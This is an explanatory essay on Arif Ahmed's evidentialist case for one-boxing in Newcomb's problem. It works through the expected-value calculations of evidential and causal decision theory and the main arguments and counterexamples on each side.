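# Arif Ahmed and the evidentialist case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

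## What evidential decision theory says and why it recommends one box

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about rational choice. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box and left it empty if she expected you to two-box. You know all this, including that nothing you do today can change what she did.

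| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick brought it to wide attention in 1969. Nozick had tried it on friends and students. Almost all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly between the two answers, according to the report Spencer quotes in a review of the 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*. Unlike Ahmed, professional philosophers tend to favor taking two boxes. Spencer notes that about 60% of those who took a side in the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, were two-boxers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 give 39.03% for two boxes, 31.19% for one box and 30.81% for some other answer, among 1,071 respondents. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well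 enough. PhilPapers warns against comparing these figures directly with those from 2009, since the populations differed. The preference for two boxes is stronger among specialists. A breakdown by field, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, has 73% of 48 decision theorists taking two boxes and 21% taking one.

The best-known defence of one-boxing, the minority answer, is Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Ahmed taught philosophy at Cambridge when the book came out. He now directs work on free speech and academic freedom at the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS looking at ways to test if free speech changes are working* (2026).

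### Two ways of weighing an option

Evidential and causal decision theory share a method. Take each way things might turn out, multiply its value by a probability, and add up the products. They disagree about which probability to use. Write Cr for your credence, meaning your degree of belief, and V for value. The evidential value of an act A is

EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O)

where O runs over the possible outcomes and Cr(O | A) is your credence in an outcome given that you choose A. The causal value is

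CV(A) = Σ Cr(S) × V(A and S)

where S runs over states of the world that your choice cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem there are two such states: the million is in the box, or it is not. The act has dropped out of the credence term, so whatever your choice would indicate about the box makes no difference to the sum.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works the problem for someone who is 99% confident that the forecast was right, whichever option she takes, and who values money in proportion to its amount. The evidential values are

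One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The 99% figure does not enter the causal calculation. Let m be your credence, whatever its value, that the million is in the box.

One box: 1,000,000m

Two boxes: 1,001,000m + 1,000(1 − m) = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Two-boxing leads by exactly 1,000, for every value of m.

An evidentialist takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If the predictor's reliability is r, one-boxing has an evidential value of 1,000,000r, and two-boxing has 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000r is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when r exceeds 0.5005. The evidentialist therefore doesn't need the near-infallible predictor of the usual story, only that the probability of the million given one-boxing exceed its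 probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

### The case for taking both

A dominance argument, rather than these sums, persuades most two-boxers. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, two boxes get you $1,001,000 and one box gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, two boxes get you $1,000 and one box gets you nothing. Two-boxing *causally dominates* one-boxing because it is better, by $1,000, in every state that your choice cannot influence, and two-boxers hold that you should never take a dominated option.

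Schwarz's lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* make the same point more vividly. Suppose a friend helped to prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since she knows everything relevant and you know her advice before she gives it, it seems perverse to do the opposite.

Everyone agrees, though, that dominance reasoning needs a restriction, and another of Schwarz's examples shows why. A student notes that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in either case she will have had more fun if she did not study. Not studying dominates, but the reasoning fails because studying makes passing much more likely. Causalists conclude that dominance applies only when the states are causally independent of the acts. Ahmed instead holds, as Weirich (2015) explains in a review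 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, that dominance applies only when the states are *evidentially* independent of the acts, so that choosing one act rather than another would give you no evidence about which state obtains. Both restrictions block the student's argument, but only the causalist's allows the argument for two boxes. Weirich concludes that an appeal to dominance cannot settle the dispute, which seems right, since the two theories disagree about when dominance applies.

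The friend is harder for an evidentialist to dismiss. Her signal gives you no evidence about the opaque box, since it is the same whatever the box holds. But suppose she offered instead to tell you what is inside. An evidentialist would pay her $500, and a good deal more, to keep quiet. Once you know the contents, your choice gives no further evidence about them, so you will take both boxes, and people who take both have very probably found the opaque one empty. This preference for ignorance is consistent, but it is an odd result for a theory of rational choice, and it counts against one-boxing. In favor of one-boxing, people who do it leave much richer on average.

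### Jeffrey's theory of news

Evidential decision theory began with Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Ahmed defends Jeffrey's version. In earlier theories, an act was a rule assigning a consequence to each state of the world, and you had credences about states but not about your own acts. Jeffrey, building on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, treated acts, states and consequences all as propositions. Choosing to take one box meant making the proposition "I take one box" true. That proposition could have a probability, just as "it will be sunny tomorrow" could, and it could be evidence for other propositions.

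Evidential decision theory ranks propositions by desirability. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* states that a proposition's desirability is the expected value of the world given that the proposition is true. You can rank a sunny day above a rainy one this way even though you can't control the weather. This is why the theory is usually described as ranking acts as news. The best act is the one you would be happiest to learn you were going to perform.

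Jeffrey's rule uses no causal notions, which is much of its appeal. Philosophers have argued for centuries over what causation is, while the definition of conditional probability fits on one line. The rule also has the technical advantage of giving the same answer however you divide the world into states. The causalist has to find the right division before calculating, and which division is right depends on what causes what. Ahmed takes the point about causation further than Jeffrey did. He opens his preface with "Causality is a pointless superstition", then explains that he argues only for "pointless" in the book. He grants that there are causes and asks whether beliefs about them play any special part in deciding.

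### Why Jeffrey would not take one box

Jeffrey did not want the verdict that his own theory gives. In the 1983 edition of the book he added a test called *ratifiability*. An option passes if, on the supposition that you have finally decided on it, carrying it out still looks at least as good as carrying out any alternative. Suppose you have decided on one box. You are now confident that the million is there, because the predictor is good at forecasting decisions. With your decision already taken into account, taking the transparent box as well would give you no further evidence about the opaque one. It would just add $1,000, so one-boxing fails. Now suppose you have decided on both boxes. You expect the opaque box to be empty, and leaving the transparent one behind would cost you $1,000. Two-boxing therefore passes, and Jeffrey reaches the causalist's answer using what look like evidentialist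 ideas.

In some problems no option is ratifiable, so a rule that tells you to pick among the ratifiable options gives no advice, as Schwarz's post *Back to ratificationism?* observes. Jeffrey came to accept that the test breaks down in certain cases, and he gave it up. The philosopher James Joyce, a leading causalist, thinks Jeffrey's reasons for doing so were poor but that the test could not have helped him anyway. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that ratificationist reasoning, where it is valid, presupposes causal decision theory. The steps just given illustrate the worry, since they hold the contents of the box fixed while the act varies, and causalists hold fixed whatever the act cannot affect.

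Jeffrey's last position was more radical. He denied that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. In a real decision, he argued in *Decision*, your inclination towards an act can shift while the probability of each result *given* the act stays where it was. Newcomb problems violate this, for a start because they can supply too much information. Suppose you know that 99% of two-boxers and 1% of one-boxers find the opaque box empty, and also that 99% of the people who meet an empty box are two-boxers. Then by elementary probability the odds that you yourself will two-box are

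(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1

or fifty-fifty, before you have started to think. If the percentages cannot budge then neither can your credence about what you will do, and there is nothing left for deliberation to change.

Kment's statement of the problem avoids this part of the argument. It gives the predictor's reliability conditional on each option but omits the share of empty boxes that go to two-boxers, so it leaves your own choice open. Jeffrey's deeper complaint is that the correlation could not plausibly survive deliberation. He pictures your choice and the forecast as two independent draws from one urn, which holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. At first your own draw is informative, because you have no idea of the proportion. The forecast is "2" with probability two thirds if you draw a "2", and one third if you draw a "1". As you deliberate, you become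 surer of the proportion, so you learn less from your draw. Once the gap between the two probabilities falls below one in a thousand, the evidential formula itself favours two boxes. On this picture, deliberating was a way of finding out what you had already decided. Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase, in which every step looks sound but the whole is impossible.

Joyce replies that Jeffrey has misjudged what a deliberating person knows about herself. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the immediate causes of her act that she can create evidence as she decides, and this evidence can outweigh any earlier statistics about people like her. She is therefore free to believe what she likes about her own next act. Joyce concludes that she can see the problem as a real decision, and that evidential decision theory gets it wrong. An evidentialist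 can accept most of this. If Joyce's argument works, it shows that the player really does choose, which rules out Jeffrey's defence that Newcomb's problem is not a real decision. Showing that she should choose two boxes takes a further argument, such as the dominance argument. Ahmed, the best-known evidentialist defender of one-boxing, never wanted Jeffrey's defence, because he embraces the verdict that Jeffrey, the theory's founder, spent decades trying to avoid.

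### The tickle defence

In one family of cases, Ahmed, too, denies that the theories conflict. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but the two are correlated because a lesion causes both. The statistician R. A. Fisher took a genetic version of this hypothesis seriously in the 1950s, and tobacco companies promoted it. In Schwarz's version of the case, smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. Your credence in cancer is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't.

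Smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

Abstain: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

An evidentialist should apparently give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid a bad sign. Nearly everyone finds this absurd, and for a long time such cases were the standard objection to the theory.

Ahmed answers with the tickle defence, which he discusses in his chapter on realistic cases. Its first premise is that the lesion leads people to smoke only through their beliefs and desires, for instance by giving them a craving. Its second is that the smoker knows her own beliefs and desires so well that she learns nothing more about them from her choice. When she notices her craving, her credence in cancer rises to some figure c, which is the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth −9c + (1 − c), or 1 − 10c, and abstaining is worth −10c. Smoking is worth 1 more, so evidential and causal decision theory both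 recommend it.

Nothing in Newcomb's problem supports the defence's premises. One-boxers and two-boxers both want money and have the same beliefs about the set-up, but they reason differently from there. An accurate predictor must be detecting that difference, or something else besides your beliefs and desires. So you can know that you want the money and still regard your choice as strong evidence about what is in the box.

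The philosopher Ellery Eells thought the defence could be extended to this case. As Huttegger (2023) recounts in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells held that any common cause of a rational person's choice must work through her beliefs and desires, so a reflective player will end up with all the information her act could give her. Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument by considering a player whose credence about her choice drifts towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong and she drifts towards one box. As she becomes more certain, the correlation weakens until the two acts have equal evidential value. The drift then stops, and reflection has left her leaning towards one box without being certain she will take it. Huttegger shows that other plausible models of deliberation avoid this result,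 so evidential and causal decision theory agree in more cases, but concedes that they still conflict where a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

A more ordinary conflict arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners separately choose whether to confess. In Schwarz's version, both get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. If you are one of them, confessing is better for you whatever your partner does. But suppose she is a lot like you, and you are 80% confident that she will choose as you do.

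Confess: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4

Stay silent: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4

Evidential decision theory recommends silence in the Prisoner's Dilemma when you and the other prisoner think alike, because your choice is then evidence about hers. Knowing your own desires doesn't change this, since you knew from the start that you both want a short sentence. Ahmed counts the dilemma among the realistic cases, and he sets it up with money so that its payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem exactly. Each player may take or leave $1,000, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. The other player takes the predictor's place, and the break-even point is again 50.05%. An evidentialist therefore cannot dismiss one-boxing as relevant only to science fiction, because people do sometimes deal with others who think as they do.

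### Whether the theories really part

Three chapters in Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018) question whether the disagreement is what it seems. In one of them, José Luis Bermúdez argues that no ideal agent could face a Newcomb problem, which he defines as a case where evidential and causal decision theory give different answers. As Gallow explains in a review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases you can gather all the readily available evidence about the forecast before you choose. Your choice then adds no further evidence, so evidentialists will take both boxes too. This argument closely resembles Eells's and has the same weakness. If the predictor relies on something you cannot discover by reflection, your choice is still correlated with the forecast when you make it.

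Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, aim for agreement on one box instead. They borrow a story from the philosopher Michael Dummett about a man who finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. If each click costs him tuppence, he has a Newcomb problem. Price and Liu ask the causalist how she knows that the click does not cause the absence of a bill. If "cause" just means whatever it is rational to use as a means, she must settle what is rational before she can say what causes what, so she can't use her theory to decide what is rational. She might instead define causes independently, for example as never coming later than their effects. She must then explain why the order of events in time should determine what it is rational to do. Spencer sketches an answer for her. Rational people maximise their expectation of an option's actual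 value, which on the causal account is what you would get if you took it. This makes the link between rationality and causation indirect and no longer mysterious, though Spencer leaves open whether the causal account of actual value can be defended.

Reuben Stern argues in his chapter that an evidentialist will take both boxes if she has some way of choosing that the predictor cannot foresee, because a choice made that way is no evidence about what is in the box. If every way of choosing is foreseeable, she will take one. Stern infers that evidentialists and causalists disagree less about the norms of rational choice than about what choosing is. Gallow accepts this analysis of the evidentialist but rejects the inference, because a causalist takes both boxes whether or not his choice is predictable. The two can therefore agree completely about the nature of choice and still choose differently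 when they face a good predictor.

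## Whether one-boxers' greater wealth shows that they choose well

If an evidentialist and a causalist each faced Newcomb's problem once a month, the evidentialist would soon be much richer. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 a round and two-boxers $101,000. David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported in 1981 that one-boxers were asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The main argument for one-boxing is named after this taunt, and Ahmed relies on that argument heavily in his 2014 book.

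### The argument in premises

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, separates two versions of the argument. One uses expected returns:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher expected return than two-boxing.
2. An option is rational if and only if no alternative has a higher expected return.
3. So one-boxing is the only rational option.

Premise 2 begs the question. The "expected return" on one-boxing is what one-boxers get on average, which is its evidential expected value. The premise therefore amounts to the claim that rational people maximise evidential expected value, which causalists deny.

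Wells thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow evidential decision theory end up richer, on average, than people who follow causal decision theory.
2. The best explanation is that evidential decision theory gives rational advice there and causal decision theory gives irrational advice.
3. So evidential decision theory gives the rational advice in Newcomb's problem.

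Causalists accept premise 1 of this version because it follows from the description of the problem. They therefore have to find a better explanation of the gap in wealth.

### The opportunity defence

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that two-boxers are poorer because they had no chance at the million, and Lewis and Joyce later endorsed this reply. Nearly every one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while nearly every two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000 and took the larger amount.

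Wells supports this defence with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but yesterday the expert judged your eye colour instead of predicting your choice, and she put the million in the opaque box if she judged that your eyes were blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is far richer but misses out on $1,000 every month by not taking both boxes. If blue-eyed people generally took one box and everyone else took both, an argument just like the one above would imply that one-boxing is rational in Bluecomb. Nobody believes that, and evidential decision theory doesn't imply it, because you already know your eye colour and your choice gives you no further evidence about it.

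Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for those with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells argues that this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes explain Blue's.

An evidentialist will say that the cases differ in a way that matters. Green knows that her eyes are green, but a player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is strong evidence about it. Bluecomb shows that the people who do best need not be the people who choose best, but it can't show that this difference is irrelevant, because the two theories disagree about whether it matters.

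In his 2014 book Ahmed grants that, whatever is in the opaque box, you would get more by taking both, but he says this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists simply have an intuition that it matters how things would be if you acted otherwise, and keep to it although people who ignore such things consistently do better. Schwarz answers in *Why ain'cha rich?* that statistics about who does better are relevant only if they compare people who face the same choice. First-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Causalists count two choices as the same when everything outside the chooser's control is the same, including the contents of the box, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Ahmed counts them as the same when the choosers have the same information, and in that comparison one-boxers do better. Schwarz concludes that neither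 side can defend its way of counting without assuming its own theory.

### Which opportunities count

In his own chapter of the 2018 volume *Newcomb's Problem*, Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison of wealth must be between people with equal opportunities, but argues that causalists have the wrong idea of an opportunity. As Spencer reports the chapter, you have a *C-opportunity* to get a prize if you get it because of what you do, or if you would have had a real chance of it by acting differently. A two-boxer with an empty opaque box had no C-opportunity to get the million. Something is an *E-opportunity* for you if, while you deliberate, your confidence that it will come about depends on what you currently intend to do. The million is an E-opportunity for everyone who faces a reliable but fallible predictor, since each player grows more confident of getting it as she leans towards one-boxing.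 By this measure, all the players have equal opportunities, and the one-boxers still end up richer.

Spencer objects that you could then improve people's opportunities by deluding them. If poor people who have no way to become rich are convinced that hard work will make them rich, wealth becomes an E-opportunity for them, though their prospects are as bad as ever. Ahmed could answer this example by requiring that the beliefs be well founded, but that wouldn't answer another of Spencer's points, which involves no delusion. Someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 seems to have better opportunities than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, even if neither can tell which choice she faces. E-opportunities seem closer to what a person can reasonably hope for than to opportunities.

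### From a monitored voter to a Newcomb problem

Ahmed (2019) takes another approach in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, starting from cases in which many philosophers already agree that someone lacks an opportunity. Harry Frankfurt introduced such cases in 1969 to show that you can be responsible for something you could not have avoided doing.

Jones is about to vote in the 2008 US presidential election by pressing "M" for McCain or "O" for Obama. A certain pattern always occurs in his brain a few seconds before he chooses "M", but it can also occur when he doesn't choose "M". A man named Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that detects the pattern. In each of the following cases, the pattern never occurs, Black does nothing, and Jones presses "O" because he wants to.

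1. If the chip had detected the pattern, Black would have made Jones choose Obama. Jones therefore seems to have no opportunity to vote for McCain.
2. The chip only monitors Jones, and Black has no way to interfere. Jones has the opportunity to vote for McCain, if people ever have opportunities that they don't take.
3. If the chip had detected the pattern, Black would have reprogrammed the voting machine so that both buttons recorded a vote for Obama. Jones can press "M", since nobody would stop him, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.
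4. The machine now pays out money, and Jones knows how it works. Pressing "O" pays $1,000. If the chip had detected the pattern, Black would have set both buttons to pay an extra $1,000,000. Jones can press "M", but by the reasoning of the earlier cases he has no opportunity to press "M" *without* getting the million.

The last case is a Newcomb problem in which "M" is one-boxing and "O" is two-boxing. Everyone who presses "M" gets the million, so evidential decision theory recommends "M" as long as Black detects the pattern in fewer than 99.9% of those who press "O". Causal decision theory recommends "O", which pays $1,000 more whether or not the pattern has occurred. But if Jones can press "M", and can't press it without getting the million, then he can get the million. So if he presses "O" and leaves with $1,000, he can't complain that he had no opportunity to do better.

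Ahmed claims to have proved that if the voter in the first case has no opportunity to vote for McCain, then the opportunity defence fails in the last case. A causalist can accept this conditional and deny that the voter lacks the opportunity. If Jones had chosen McCain, and everything his choice could not affect had stayed the same, the pattern would still not have occurred, so Black would not have intervened and the vote would have counted. By the same reasoning, Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed "M" in the last case. Ahmed concedes that this reply is consistent. It commits the causalist to saying that Frankfurt's followers are wrong about such voters, which is a minor drawback for anyone who had no stake in the debate about free will.

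Denying that Jones could press "M" would be less promising. His brain may have made pressing "M" impossible at the moment he pressed "O", but he could have waited and pressed "M" later.

Ahmed also doubts that lacking an opportunity in the causalist's sense is a good excuse. He borrows an example from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. It seems reasonable to blame someone who takes both. But the stakes may explain that reaction, since anyone with even a slight doubt about causal decision theory should hesitate to risk a million lives for a stick of gum.

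### Paying not to look

Causalists have attacks of their own, beginning with the evidentialist's willingness to pay a friend not to tell her what is in the opaque box. Suppose now that she will see inside it before she chooses unless she pays a fee. She will take both boxes if she looks and one if she doesn't, so with a 90% reliable predictor her expectations are

Look, then take both: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

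Don't look, then take one: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

She will therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Wells notes that this violates I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather evidence before a decision if the evidence costs next to nothing.

However odd this is, it doesn't make her poorer than a causalist, who looks, takes both boxes and averages $101,000. Causalists needed a case in which evidentialists lose money, but Lewis looked for one and decided there was none.

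In 2008, Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win or lose your bet. The evidentialist reasons that if she is going to win, it is better to win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, it is better to lose $1 than $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causalist who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

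Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that a bettor cannot foresee the loss from the evidence she has when she bets. Those who back the Red Sox do better both among people who have heard that they will win and among people who have heard that they will lose. Wells agrees that Arntzenius's argument fails. Schwarz objects that judging a decision by what the chooser's evidence at the time leads her to expect, given each option, simply applies evidential decision theory again.

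### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells designed his own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, so that nobody could blame the result on unequal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying is plainly foolish, since you can get the same box for free. Taking it for free gains $1,000 on average, and buying it loses $2,000 on average.

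After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy, and sets a light accordingly.

| | Predicted to take the box for free | Predicted to buy the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | Light on or off, by coin toss |
| Box holds the bill | Light on or off, by coin toss | Light off |

You will see the light before you choose, unless you pay $2,000 not to.

Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and you buy, the box must hold the cheque. If the light is on and you take the box for free, the chance of the cheque is only two thirds. If the light is off, the chance is one third if you buy and zero if you don't. The evidential values are

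Light on, buy: 3,000

Light on, take for free: 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 ≈ 2,667

Light off, buy: 1/3 × 3,000 − 2/3 × 7,000 ≈ −3,667

Light off, take for free: −4,000

An evidentialist who looks at the light will buy the box whether the light is on or off. Before she looks, she expects buying to lose her $2,000 on average. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average. The evidentialist has the same chance of a cheque but always ends up $2,000 worse off than the causalist.

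The evidentialist might say that she does worse only because she can't commit in advance to looking at the light and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit in advance either and still does better, so this inability can't explain why the evidentialist ends up poorer.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which evidentialists do worse. The example yields four possible decision problems, and evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though they typically have better opportunities too. Ahmed also gives a case in which, he argues, causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer.

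One natural way to get four problems is to split the second stage by whether the light is on, and the first stage by whether people expect to buy if they look. Buyers make $3,000 when the light is on, while the others average $2,667, and buyers also lose less when it is off. On both theories, anyone who expects to buy after looking should pay the fee at the first stage, including a causalist who thinks she is about to become an evidentialist, and anyone who expects to take the box for free should keep her money. The evidentialist and the causalist act differently at the first stage only because they expect to do different things later. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject evidential decision theory, agree with Ahmed that the two are not facing the same problem.

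Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks this reply undermines the original argument as well. In Newcomb's problem, too, the players have different beliefs, since the causalist expects an empty box because she knows she will take both, and the evidentialist expects a full one. But both players in Newcomb's problem agree on how likely the million is *given* each choice, and evidential decision theory uses only those probabilities. At the first stage of Newcomb Coin Toss, the players disagree about what will happen given that they look. Ahmed can therefore reject Wells's comparison and keep his own. He still has to accept that an evidentialist will pay $2,000 to stop herself from making a choice that her own theory will recommend.

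### Two later cases

Weatherson offers a game meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint. You see how a fair coin lands and announce "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has already predicted what you would say on heads and on tails, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. On heads, "Up" is clearly best, paying 40 if the demon guesses right and 400 if he guesses wrong. On tails, an evidentialist says "Down". The demon will have foreseen this, so he can tell from her announcement how the coin landed, and she gets 44. If she said "Up" on tails, he would probably have foreseen that instead and would have to guess blindly, which is worth 34 to her. Over many games she averages 42. A follower of one version of causal decision theory, defended by Dmitri Gallow, says "Up" whichever way the coin lands, so the demon can never do better than guess, and this player averages 127.

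Everyone who sees tails has the same beliefs about the demon, so Ahmed can't object as he did to Wells. But he can point out that among players who see tails, the evidentialists do better, with 44 against the causalists' 34. They do worse only when the coin lands heads. Both players then say "Up", and the causalist gets more for the same announcement because of what she *would* have done on tails. Weatherson doesn't claim that the game refutes evidential decision theory. He concludes that average wealth favours different theories in different games and so can't support evidential decision theory. If the prize of 400 were below 60, for example, the evidentialist would come out ahead, although neither theory's advice would change.

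Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that we should judge success by comparing whole decision theories, or dispositions to choose, instead of single acts. An agent with the most successful disposition takes one box even when both boxes are transparent, a choice that evidential and causal decision theory both reject.

Isaacs and Levinstein have a case that is harder for Ahmed to answer. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

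If John is someone who doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. One version of the case has one bright light and one dim light, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when you don't know what time it is. In that version, his credence is about 0.867 if he is someone who pays. According to evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay.

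Paying does nothing to prevent torture, so payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers and are a dollar or two poorer. Unlike the evidentialist who pays not to look in the box, John isn't protecting himself from a later choice he would regret. The one statistic in the payers' favour is that a smaller share of their red lights is followed by torture, because they have paid for extra red lights. If Ahmed sorts people by the evidence they have when they choose, he has to use this statistic, which favours spending money to make bad news less informative.

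## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Arguments about wealth tend to go unresolved because the two sides disagree about what comparison is fair. Ahmed's other main strategy is to look for decisions with the structure of Newcomb's problem in which almost everyone prefers the evidentialist's answer. If causal dominance is a bad guide in those decisions, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it in Newcomb's problem.

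### Betting on the Past

Let P be the proposition that the state of the world long ago, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you will now lower your hand. You must either raise or lower it, and each movement places a bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower your hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You are certain that determinism is true, you think that people in a deterministic world still make free choices, and you know that you can't affect the distant past. If p is your credence in P, the causal values are

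Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Lower: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your hand comes out $9 ahead of lowering it whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends raising it. But if you raise your hand, then nothing guaranteed that you would lower it, so P is false and you lose $1. If you lower your hand, P is true and you win $1. You know all this before you choose, so evidential decision theory recommends lowering your hand.

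In a draft of the argument, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed points out that a bookmaker could take a dollar from every hand-raiser, as often as they were willing to play. He reports that everyone he tried the case on preferred to lower their hand, including some causalists, who insisted that their theory doesn't really recommend raising it. Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor has the same structure, but many causalists are content to take both boxes in that case. Newcomb's problem is also easier to dismiss as fantasy, since the hand-raising case relies on determinism and free choice, and plenty of sensible people believe in both.

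The example doesn't depend on determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy, and some past state Q has a probability of 20% if you raise your hand and 80% if you lower it. Raising your hand wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 if it didn't, while lowering it wins $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 if it didn't. The causal value of raising is $2 higher, yet people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who lower them gain 20 cents.

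A causalist can still defend raising. If you raise your hand and lose $1, then P was false, and as Weirich explains, you would have lost even more by lowering it. Schwarz leans this way in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, and he suspects that much of the intuition for lowering comes from how Ahmed presents the case. A bookmaker could settle these bets just by watching your hand, and if your hand determines the payout, you should clearly lower it. Schwarz therefore removes the bookmaker. In his version, you strongly wish that the world was once in one of the states that lead to your lowering your hand, but you also enjoy raising it. Since you can do nothing about the past, you may as well raise your hand. Raising seems much less foolish here, which suggests that the betting format accounts for some of the intuition.

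But Ahmed also puts the point another way. In every possibility a causalist considers where you raise your hand and P is true, a law of nature fails. Raising your hand is therefore like betting at ten to one that the laws will fail in the next few minutes.

### Betting on the Laws

Schwarz finds Ahmed's companion case much harder to answer. In it, you have strong evidence that L, a deterministic theory, correctly states the laws of nature. You must affirm or deny L, and you care only about speaking truly. Speaking truly is worth 1 to you and speaking falsely is worth 0. Surely you should affirm L.

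Many causal theories compare what *would* happen if you performed each act. On David Lewis's standard account, you work this out by keeping the past as it was until just before the act and then allowing a "small miracle", a slight breach of the actual laws, if the act needs one. Kment sets out what follows:

1. Suppose that you would speak truly if you affirmed L. Then L holds in the imagined situation where you affirm it.
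2. That situation has the same past as the actual world. Since L is deterministic, this past and L together guarantee that you affirm L.
3. Now imagine that you deny L instead, again with the same past. L must fail in this situation, because otherwise you would have affirmed it.
4. So you would also speak truly if you denied L.

Whenever you would speak truly by affirming L, then, you would also speak truly by denying it. So your credence that you would speak truly by denying L is at least as high as your credence that you would speak truly by affirming it. These credences are the causal values of the two acts, so causal decision theory never prefers affirming L, however good your evidence for L. The two acts tie if L is true, but denying L normally does better if L is false, so even a slight doubt about L is enough to favour denying it.

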